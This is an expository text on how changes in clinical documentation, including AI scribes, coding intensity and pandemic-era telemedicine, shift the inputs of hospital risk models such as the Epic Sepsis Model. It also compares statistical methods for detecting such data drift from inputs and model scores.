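### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Adoption can be much faster within one organisation. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studies the rollout of a scribe called Abridge in a network of six hospitals. More than half of the physicians used it within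 a month of getting access, and nearly all within 14 months. They kept the AI-drafted note after 29% of recorded sessions, but when they accepted its text, they left more than 80% of it unchanged.

For a model that reads these notes, the recording process changes one physician at a time. It can change again, without any decision by the hospital, when Abridge releases new versions of its models.

The effect of AI scribes on note length varies between studies. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter, after adjustment for differences between patients, than notes written without one, which averaged about 11,000 characters. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe's notes were longer in most sections, but only the sections on signs and the plan contained more substantive information, and the notes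 included fewer symptom variables. The scribe often failed to summarise the physical examination because doctors had not said their findings aloud in enough detail. A blank in such a note may therefore mean that the doctor found something but did not say it, a pattern that a model could not have learned from typed notes.

Scribes may also change how certain a note sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final notes in 62,811 note sections from the University of California's outpatient clinics. Where clinicians reworded a sentence, they added hedging words such as "likely" to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. The most common single substitution was "possibly" for "likely". These edits suggest that clinicians found the drafts somewhat too definite, but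 the rate of hedging per word hardly changed, because the reworded passages contained 49% more hedging words after editing and were also 43% longer. The study also does not compare scribe notes with the notes the same clinicians wrote before they had a scribe, which is the comparison that matters for a model trained on the earlier notes.

### Scribes, diagnosis codes and billing

More complete notes can support more diagnosis codes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, collected early reports, including one from Texas Oncology in which recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Much of their evidence comes from vendors or from the health systems that bought the scribes. Suppose a readmission model adds 0.2 to the log-odds for each recorded diagnosis. An extra 1.1 diagnoses would raise the predicted odds by about 25%. Dai and colleagues point out that the extra diagnoses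 are often real conditions that busy clinicians used to leave out, but this makes little difference to a model that learned from records in which those conditions were missing.

Researchers disagree about whether the rise in billing reflects more care or fuller records. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not (*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, 2026). According to UCSF, the adopters' weekly billed work rose by 5.8% relative to the others, and their visits by 2.8%. Billed work per visit therefore rose by about 3%, and Holmgren said it was still unclear whether this came from additional services or changes in coding. The adopters were volunteers, so they may differ from other physicians.

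Aslim and colleagues had a stronger design, because physicians in their network got access to the scribe at different times and did not know the date in advance. Access raised billed work by about 20%, with five or six more visits a month and about three more visits billed at the two most complex levels. Aslim and colleagues conclude that the complex visits reflect care that physicians delivered rather than more intensive coding, because the scribe captures each visit more completely. But this argument does not separate delivered care from changes in recording. If a fuller note lets a physician bill the same visit at a higher level, that is a recording change even if the care was real.

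Treatment data offer a better check. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims to study anemia from blood loss after childbirth. In hospitals where the diagnosis had grown by more than 30%, coded anemia rose from 4.0% of maternity stays in mid-2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, coded anemia rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. An insurer then audited maternity cases at one hospital system with extreme growth in the diagnosis, and fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for it.

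This is good evidence of a change in coding, but part of the rise could be overdue recording of real cases, since mild anemia needs no transfusion and the hospitals with rapid rises started well below the rest. The evidence that AI caused the change is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues work for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, who pay these bills. They did not measure which hospitals used AI and rely on the timing, because the rise coincided with the spread of AI tools.

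The American Hospital Association replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospital patients are sicker, citing a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. That index is calculated from the payment groups that hospitals bill, so more intensive coding would raise it even if the patients were the same. The association also points to revised coding rules for visits, a fair objection to some of the evidence. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports that high-level visits by established patients rose by 7 to 12 percentage points at six health systems between 2018 and 2024. That period includes the 2021 rule change, and the analysis has no comparison group.

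Insurers have begun to respond, which may change the codes again. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna started to reduce many high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the level billed. If a model takes its inputs from paid claims, visits could then appear simpler in its data for no medical reason.

### Models that read AI-written notes

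In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) directly tested whether AI-written text affects the models that read it. They had seven language models write the hospital-course section of the discharge summary for 300 patients from the older Boston data, which predate AI scribes. Each model read the same patient's record with and without added text, so any consistent difference had to come from the record.

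Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into patient records. All seven models they tested then wrote worse summaries, as measured by overlap with the clinicians' own. When the inserted text made up half the record, the main model's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of text copied from human notes. The effect was about half as large as the ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. Summaries did not get worse when a model merely rephrased copied notes, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their wording.

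The other experiment added a diagnosis that the record did not support and worded it as an open possibility. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. The model almost always kept the tentative wording, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged the added diagnosis to be unsupported in only 14. The model had repeated the diagnosis in seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

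These errors were inserted artificially, and real scribe notes may contain fewer or different ones. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a slower risk, in which developers train new models on AI-written records that leave out abnormal findings, and the models learn to treat the absence of those findings as normal.

No published study appears to have tested whether a risk model already in use, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, became less accurate when a hospital introduced scribes. A staggered rollout like the one Aslim and colleagues studied would allow such a test, because physicians with and without scribes work in the same hospitals for several months.

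## Sepsis alerts and remote care during COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Later papers often cite the episode as an example of dataset shift. Whether a recording change was involved is less clear, because within a few weeks COVID-19 changed which patients were in hospital, what illnesses they had and possibly how staff charted their care. The pandemic also moved many clinic visits to video or telephone, and this had a much clearer effect on the records.

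### The Epic Sepsis Model

The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The first version is a penalized logistic regression. Epic developed it from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Its inputs range from vital signs to chronic illnesses, and the STAT and MIT team copied them for its replicas. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

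The model had performed poorly at Michigan even before the pandemic. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Ötles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It sent alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. This means it sent alerts in 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without it. AUROCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

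Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap between Epic's figures and his team's to how sepsis was labelled. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh's team used a definition closer to Medicare's and the CDC's, and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. He says Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

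The first version also uses antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order is a good predictor of a label based on clinicians' actions, but by the time it appears in the record, someone already suspects an infection.

### The pause in Michigan and the count in 24 hospitals

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected scores from Michigan and three other health systems to find out whether the nurses' reports matched the number of alerts. They counted at most one alert per patient per day, at a threshold of 6, and lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. The table shows six of the 14 weeks.

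| Start of week, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the weeks starting at day −21 and day 21, the number of patients fell by 35% and alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who stayed away were probably healthier than the rest. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have caused an alert, the remaining patients would still have caused 953 alerts a day, and the share with an alert would have risen to 953/6,634, or about 14%. The actual share was 21%, so emptier wards can explain at most 5 of the 11 percentage points. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from a change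 in what the score meant.

In the weekly figures, most of the fall in patient numbers came before most of the rise in alerts. From day 0 to day 14, the number of patients fell by 30% while alerts rose by 13%. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by another 5% but alerts rose by 44%, presumably because COVID-19 patients were filling the beds. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more among smaller ones.

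### Sicker patients or a score with a new meaning

In July 2021, Singh and his co-authors described the Michigan alerts as "spurious" in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that includes a checklist for noticing such problems. They attributed the alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics and wrote that dataset shift had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A change in demographics alone would be covariate shift, but if fever now usually meant COVID-19, the same score would imply a lower risk of bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift.

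Wong and colleagues are more cautious in the 24-hospital study, which Singh also co-wrote. They mention dataset shift as a possible cause, but say that cancelled operations and sicker patients can explain the higher share of patients with an alert. They did not measure the model's accuracy, and the letter gives no figures on it, so the nurses' reports are the main published evidence that the extra alerts were wrong.

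One way to settle the question would be to compare the proportion of alerts that were followed by sepsis before the first wave with the proportion during it. The proportion should have stayed near Michigan's earlier 12% or risen if patients were simply sicker, and fallen if the score's meaning had changed. The result would also depend on how sepsis is defined, because a severe coronavirus infection can itself cause organ failure and so count as sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. An alert for a COVID-19 patient could therefore be accurate and still prompt the wrong treatment.

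Pausing the alerts may have been sensible in either case. Only one in eight alerts identified a true case, so responding to them already took a lot of nurses' time, and more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

The Michigan case is a weak example of a recording change. A nurse would have recorded a fever of 39°C the same way in February and April. The likely cause of the fever had changed, which is a change in the world. Recording may still have played a part. Staff may have charted COVID-19 patients more often, or given antibiotics more readily to people with pneumonia, and either could have affected the model's inputs. Neither the letter nor the count addressed this.

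### The second version of the model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees instead of a regression, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the first version's from 0.65 to 0.84.

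False alarms remained common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital cannot safely use another's.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They found no drift from week to week, but the test lasted less than six months and did not cover a disruption like that of 2020.

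Gaps in the record can still affect the second version. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour of care unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had a usable score. Slower lab results during a surge would probably increase that share. At Mass General Brigham, the model treats a blank entry for oxygen delivery as room air. If a busy nurse puts a patient on oxygen and does not chart it, the model scores the patient as if they were breathing without help.

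Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the first version of its sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second.

### Three kinds of model at two German hospitals

Other models had no surge in alerts during the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports on models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital (M) and one that specialises in heart disease and diabetes (H). Researchers at the software company Dedalus and their colleagues trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital, using records up to 2017 at M and from 2017 to 2018 at H. They tested the models on records from later years, up to 2021.

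| Hospital and condition | AUROC, 2019 | AUROC, 2021 | Stays with an alert, 2019 | Stays with an alert, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, sepsis | 0.964 | 0.956 | 13.1% | 17.2% |
| M, delirium | 0.969 | 0.962 | 11.6% | 15.4% |
| M, kidney injury | 0.904 | 0.907 | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| H, sepsis | 0.974 | 0.984 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| H, delirium | 0.947 | 0.936 | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| H, kidney injury | 0.908 | 0.914 | 32.7% | 32.8% |

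None of the differences in AUROC between years was statistically significant. The team also weighed correct alerts against false ones at the thresholds clinicians would likely use, and found no significant loss of usefulness.

At hospital M, the share of stays with a sepsis alert rose every year, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis itself occurred in 1.7% of stays in both years. The 45% relative increase in alerts was about the same as the rise in the American hospitals, but it began before COVID-19. The team thinks alerts probably increased because patients' records contained more and more observations.

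If so, hospital M is a better example of a recording change than Michigan, because its model sent more alerts as the records grew while sepsis remained equally common. The evidence is mixed because records also grew at hospital H, where alerts stayed level. Stays also became longer at both hospitals, which adds observations even if staff chart at the same rate.

Calibration changed for sepsis and delirium at hospital M and slightly for sepsis at hospital H, but not for kidney injury at either. The team suspects that the difference comes from how the conditions were labeled. Sepsis and delirium labels came from ICD codes at discharge, which depend on coding policy, whereas kidney injury labels came from a standard rule based on laboratory values. Kidney injury was also more common, so its calibration might have looked steadier only because there were more cases. However, its calibration still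 did not shift when the team reduced the amount of kidney data and the share of cases. This rules out those two factors as explanations but does not show that coding was the cause.

The study's design may have made the models look more robust than a live alert would be. ICD codes do not record when an illness began, so the team evaluated each model on the whole record at the end of the stay. The team had also removed inputs that reveal a clinician's suspicion, such as laboratory tests that only high-risk patients receive. Removing them may have protected the models from changes in testing habits, and other developers could do the same.

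### What remote visits left out of the record

Remote visits removed measurements from patients' records across the US. *Use and Content of Primary Care Office-Based vs Telemedicine Care Visits* (Alexander, Tajanlangit and colleagues, 2020) is based on an audit in which about 4,000 US physicians each quarter described every patient they saw on two consecutive days. Telemedicine made up 1.1% of primary care visits in 2018–2019 and 35.3% in the second quarter of 2020. The table compares office-based and telemedicine visits in that quarter.

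| Share of visits in which the physician | Office | Telemedicine |
|---|---|---|
| recorded blood pressure | 69.7% | 9.6% |
| assessed cholesterol | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| ordered a new medicine | 44.9% | 39.3% |

The gap is much larger for blood pressure, probably because a physician can send a remote patient to a laboratory for a cholesterol test but cannot take the patient's blood pressure from a distance. The similar rates of new prescriptions suggest that remote patients often needed treatment, so a missing blood pressure reading did not mean the patient was healthy.

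In the second quarters of 2018 and 2019, according to the audit, physicians left blood pressure blank in about 30.5 million office and telemedicine visits per quarter. Only 1.4 million visits were remote, so at most 5% of the blanks could have come from telemedicine. In the second quarter of 2020 there were 49.5 million blanks, and 64% of them came from telemedicine. Most blanks now meant that the patient was somewhere else, rather than that a physician in the same room had not taken or noted a reading, perhaps because it seemed unnecessary.

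This is a recording change because the same patient at the same moment would probably have had a reading on file from an office visit, but usually not from a video call. A missing reading also became a sign of a younger patient, because patients aged 19 to 55 made up 44% of telemedicine visits in the first half of 2020 but only 32% of office visits.

Suppose that before the pandemic, patients with a blood pressure reading had a 5% risk of some outcome and those without one had a 2% risk. With readings in 74% of visits, as in the audit, the average risk would be about 4.2%. In 2020, remote visits made up 64% of visits without a reading. If remote patients had that average risk and the other patients without a reading still had a 2% risk, the overall risk for patients without a reading would be 0.64 × 4.2% + 0.36 × 2%, or about 3.4%. A model trained on the old records would still predict 2%.

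### How risk models coped with the missing measurements

A model that predicts death in cancer patients at the University of Pennsylvania may have made this kind of error. Clinicians use it to choose patients for early conversations about their future care. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) reports that the model identified substantially fewer patients as high-risk during the pandemic, and that the decline lasted. A fall in laboratory testing may have contributed. The model's AUROC and calibration did not get markedly worse, so someone monitoring only those measures could have missed that fewer patients were being offered a conversation.

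The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model with explicit rules for missing values. Its Care Assessment Needs score estimates a veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, and the department updates it weekly for more than 5 million people. The score uses the latest reading from the past year. It puts an unknown systolic blood pressure in the same category as a reading between 110 and 140, so a veteran whose pressure is 165 counts as normal after a year without a measurement. A missing result for albumin, a blood protein, has its own category.

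In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated veterans' risk scores for each December from 2016 to 2020. Nineteen inputs shifted substantially, mostly between 2019 and 2020, including telehealth use, office visits, blood pressure, pulse and albumin. Diagnoses and prescriptions hardly changed. AUROC stayed stable, but among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

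The changed inputs probably explain little of that fall. The outcome itself became rarer, dropping from 3.76% of all veterans to 2.97%. If the score had remained equally good at finding these veterans, the share among the top 10% would still have fallen to

18.3% × 2.97/3.76 = 14.5%.

This leaves about 0.2 percentage points for everything else. Kolla and colleagues also retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted, and the decline was no smaller. The score flagged 50.2% of the veterans who had the outcome in the 2019 group and 48.0% in the 2020 group. This is the clearest hint of a real loss, but the difference is within the margin of error.

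The pandemic also cannot fully explain why the outcome became rarer. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to disrupt US hospitals. By then, the outcome rate had already dropped to 3.13%, from 3.89% a year earlier. Kolla and colleagues note that better data, new diagnostic criteria, and changes in public health can all change an outcome rate, but they did not test which applied.

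At an emergency department in Southampton, England, the pandemic had the opposite effect on missing values, and the share of visits with recorded vital signs rose suddenly. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to predict which patients there would need a hospital bed. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 afterwards, with more false alarms. Breathing rate also had more influence on the predictions, which Duckworth and colleagues attribute to new procedures or record-keeping. But fewer people were walking in with wounds and other injuries. Such patients may be easy to classify, so having fewer of them could have lowered AUROC even if record-keeping had not changed.

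Developers could also adapt a model to the new conditions. According to *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, forecasts of the number of admissions continued to beat a six-week average during the pandemic. The team had retrained its models on data from after the outbreak and allowed for changes in how long admission took.

A model that predicts missed appointments needed no such changes. Hathaway, Yanamala and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, trained it on 209,408 visits to children's clinics in West Virginia from 2015 to 2018. Its AUROC was 0.90 in 2019 and again in 2020, when 35% of visits were remote. The strongest predictors were the parents' employment, the wait for the appointment, the type of insurance, earlier cancellations and the medical specialty. The clinic records all of these whether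 or not anyone examines the child, so a video visit adds no missing values. Two of the paper's authors list affiliations with private companies, one of which has a provisional patent on the model with the university. The paper gives no separate AUROC for in-person visits in 2020, so a small difference from remote visits could have gone unnoticed.

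## Detecting a change from the inputs alone

In Michigan, nurses gave the warning about the sepsis alerts. An input monitor is software meant to give such warnings automatically. It compares recent records with a reference set, usually the training data, and does not need data on patient outcomes. The simplest monitors check one value at a time, while the most powerful compare whole records but give less information about what has changed.

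### Checks on single values

A value check applies a rule written in advance, for example that the value must be a number, lie in a plausible range, have an accepted unit or belong to a list of allowed codes. It can catch the first bad record.

Hospital data often break these rules. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, on kidney disease, lists creatinine units ranging from milligrams per decilitre to moles per litre. Where a source gave no unit, the team inferred it from the distribution of the values. The right conversion also depends on the test. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* points out that converting millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre requires multiplying by 18 for glucose but by about 11.3 for creatinine. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* therefore uses a table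 of incompatible pairs of test codes and units.

Range checks work best on typical patients. Suppose a model takes glucose in milligrams per decilitre and a rule rejects anything below 20. If the laboratory switches to millimoles per litre, a healthy patient's result arrives as 5 instead of 90 and fails the check. But a dangerously high result arrives as 25 instead of 450 and passes, and the model treats it as dangerously low. Deleting the rejected values would therefore leave errors in the data for some of the sickest patients.

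Other errors also produce plausible values. In the records behind *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne*, a glucose of 4.5 millimoles per litre (81 milligrams per decilitre) lost its decimal point and appeared as 45. That value is low but possible if read as milligrams per decilitre.

### Blanks and unfamiliar codes

The next method tracks how often each feature is blank, how many incoming codes never appeared in the training data, and which old codes have stopped arriving. These checks would have caught the two most abrupt changes described so far. Item 211 went blank when the Boston hospital replaced its software, and nearly all US diagnosis codes were new in October 2015. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health*, a research agenda, recommends monitoring for new and deprecated ICD codes.

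An unfamiliar code is also strong evidence that the recording changed, because a change in how sick patients are would not create a new item number. A rise in blanks is more ambiguous, since it may mean that fewer patients needed the test.

The monitor has to count missing values before other software fills them in. The Veterans Affairs risk score puts an unknown blood pressure in the normal category, so a monitor placed after that step would find nothing missing. Where software carries old values forward, the monitor should also track their age. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes an intensive care warning model in Bern whose predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory results grew older, even for patients who deteriorated within eight hours.

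### The population stability index

The population stability index, widely used in credit scoring, measures how far a feature's distribution has moved. An analyst sorts the values into groups. If q is a group's share in the reference period and p is its share now, the index is the sum over all groups of

(p − q) × ln(p/q).

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes a common rule that a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change.

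Suppose a diagnosis flag rises from 10% to 15% of patients. The index is

0.05 × ln(0.15/0.10) − 0.05 × ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.023,

far below 0.1, although half as many patients again now have the flag. The flag would have to reach about 21% to pass the lower alarm level and 29% to pass the upper one.

A two-proportion test on the same flag asks whether chance could explain the difference. With 10,000 patients in each period, 12.5% of all patients have the flag, and

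z = 0.05 / √(0.125 × 0.875 × 2/10,000) ≈ 10.7.

Any z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, so this test raises an alarm that the index does not. The outcome also depends on the number of patients:

| Patients per period | Change in the flag | Stability index | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% to 15% | 0.023 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 10% to 15% | 0.023 | 10.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% to 10.1% | 0.00001 | 2.4 |

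The test misses a sizeable change in a small clinic and flags a trivial one in a national database. With n patients per period, z² is roughly n/2 times the index, so an alarm level of 0.1 on the index matches a 5% test only when each period has about 77 patients.

Neither measure indicates whether the change is harmful, because both would be the same if the newly flagged patients had the same risk as those already flagged or a much lower one, as with the earlier billing rule.

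The index also becomes infinite when a category appears in only one of the two periods, so new codes need a separate count. A monitor can also miss a gradual change if its reference period is too recent. Coded sepsis in US hospitals rose by about 10% a year, or less than 1% a month, so a monitor that compared each month with the one before could have missed the rise for years.

### Tests on one feature at a time

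For numeric features, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions, without dividing the values into groups. If 30% of old glucose results and 45% of new ones are below 90, the gap at 90 is 0.15. For codes and other categorical features, the chi-squared test compares the counts in each category with those expected if nothing had changed.

Testing many measurements causes false alarms. If a hospital tested each of the 181 measurements in the Boston data at the 5% level, it would get an average of about nine alarms when nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each measurement would need a p-value below 0.0003 to raise an alarm. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% per round of testing, but makes small changes harder to detect. A hospital that ran the tests daily could still have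 false alarms on about 18 days a year.

These tests also miss changes in how features relate to one another, such as the fall in the number of flagged patients over 75 in the earlier hypertension example.

### Comparing whole records

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares old and new records across many features at once. A function scores the similarity of each pair of records, from 1 for identical records to almost 0 for very different ones. The calculation adds the average similarity among old records to the average among new records, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an old record and a new one. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To check whether the result is too large to be due to chance, the software shuffles the records between the two sets many times and recalculates it each time.

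A second approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. It is trained on half of the records and tested on the rest, and an accuracy reliably above 50% means something has changed. In the hypertension example, the best rule using age and the flag would label as new the flagged patients of 75 or under and the unflagged patients over 75. It would be right 53.5% of the time, which gives a z of about 2.2 on 1,000 test records. The classifier also shows which records look most unlike the old ones, which gives an investigator a place to start.

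Both methods can miss a small change among hundreds of features, so analysts often compress the data first, but compression can also hide changes. Fernández-Narro found the switch to ICD-10 in compressed data, but principal component analysis could not connect the old and new item numbers in the Boston data.

### Monitoring the model's own scores

A monitor can also compare the model's recent scores with its earlier ones, instead of comparing inputs, using any of the tests above. A change in an input the model barely uses should not raise an alarm, because it barely affects the scores. The simplest version counts alerts, and it would have detected the rise at the German community hospital.

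Score monitoring misses any change that leaves the distribution of scores the same, as the redefined flag did.

### Which recording changes these methods can catch

Score monitoring can catch any of the seven kinds of recording change if enough scores move. The other methods are more specific:

| Recording change | Methods that can catch it | When they can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | Counts of blanks and unfamiliar codes | Software fills the gaps before the count. |
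| Split or merged | Counts of unfamiliar and vanished codes; stability index | A rare code merges into a common existing one. |
| Redefined | Single-feature tests if the value becomes more or less common; whole-record comparisons if it moves to different patients | The patients who gain and lose the value look alike in every other feature. |
| Rescaled | Unit and range checks; Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for small changes | The unit is missing and the new values are plausible. |
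| Recorded at a different time | Tests on the time of measurement or the time since the last one | The record does not store reliable times. |
| No longer recorded, or filled by a default | Counts of blanks and of repeated values | The default is also a common real value. |
| Recorded for different people | Counts of blanks; whole-record comparisons | The new selection depends on something the record lacks. |

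Apart from an unfamiliar code or a wrong unit, an alarm rarely shows whether the recording or the patients changed. Someone has to investigate.

### How the detectors compare in experiments

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these methods on two standard collections of small images. They added noise, rotated images or removed part of one class, and varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected. The table shows the proportion of changes that each method detected for different numbers of new images.

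| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the model's scores | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Separate tests on every pixel | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MMD on images compressed by a neural network | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |

Score monitoring did best on average, but its detection rate varied widely. With 10,000 images, it detected every large change but only 54% of small ones. It detected the faintest noise 10% of the time.

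Score monitoring also did well on hospital records. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They tried several detectors on artificial changes, chose MMD applied to the model's scores, and then tested it on real changes in laboratory practice. It raised an alarm when one hospital changed how many tests it ran for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and again for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. After both changes, the model did worse for some groups of patients, such as those with respiratory disease, for whom AUROC fell by 0.12. Some of these groups may be small, so the individual drops are uncertain.

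The detector found no shift when two of the hospitals adopted high-sensitivity troponin tests. It may have missed a recording change, or the model may have depended so little on troponin that its scores hardly moved. Subasri and colleagues do not report enough to tell which.

A monitor can miss a change if it has too few samples. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested a monitor that combined image features with model scores, using 239,235 chest X-rays from hospitals in Ontario. When they artificially raised the share of male patients, the monitor detected a 40% enrichment with 4,000 images but never reached significance with 500. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied by age, as with 4,000 images the monitor detected a 5% enrichment with patients aged 18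 to 35 but detected enrichment with patients over 65 only at 30%.

### Harmless alarms and harmful silence

Critics of input monitoring argue that it detects the wrong thing, because data can change without making a model worse. For example, Rabanser and colleagues found that their tests flagged the official test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, apparently because its sixes were drawn slightly differently from those in the training set, but they judged the difference harmless.

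Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made the point more rigorously with two neural networks that read chest X-rays. Each network turns an image into a long list of numbers and calculates its outputs from that list. Badea and colleagues changed the lists in ways that the final calculation ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of the lists raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs never did. When they altered the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them, the list monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

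The list monitor also missed harmful changes. In a follow-up with two other networks, Badea and colleagues shifted the outputs directly by three different amounts, and the two larger shifts worsened the Brier score. The list monitor raised no alarm in any of the six trials, while the output monitor detected the shift in all four trials with the larger shifts. In the main experiment, however, the list monitor had detected most such shifts, so neither monitor is reliably more sensitive.

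An input monitor's more serious fault is failing to signal a real drop in a model's performance. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the precision of a simulated mental-health model (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal.

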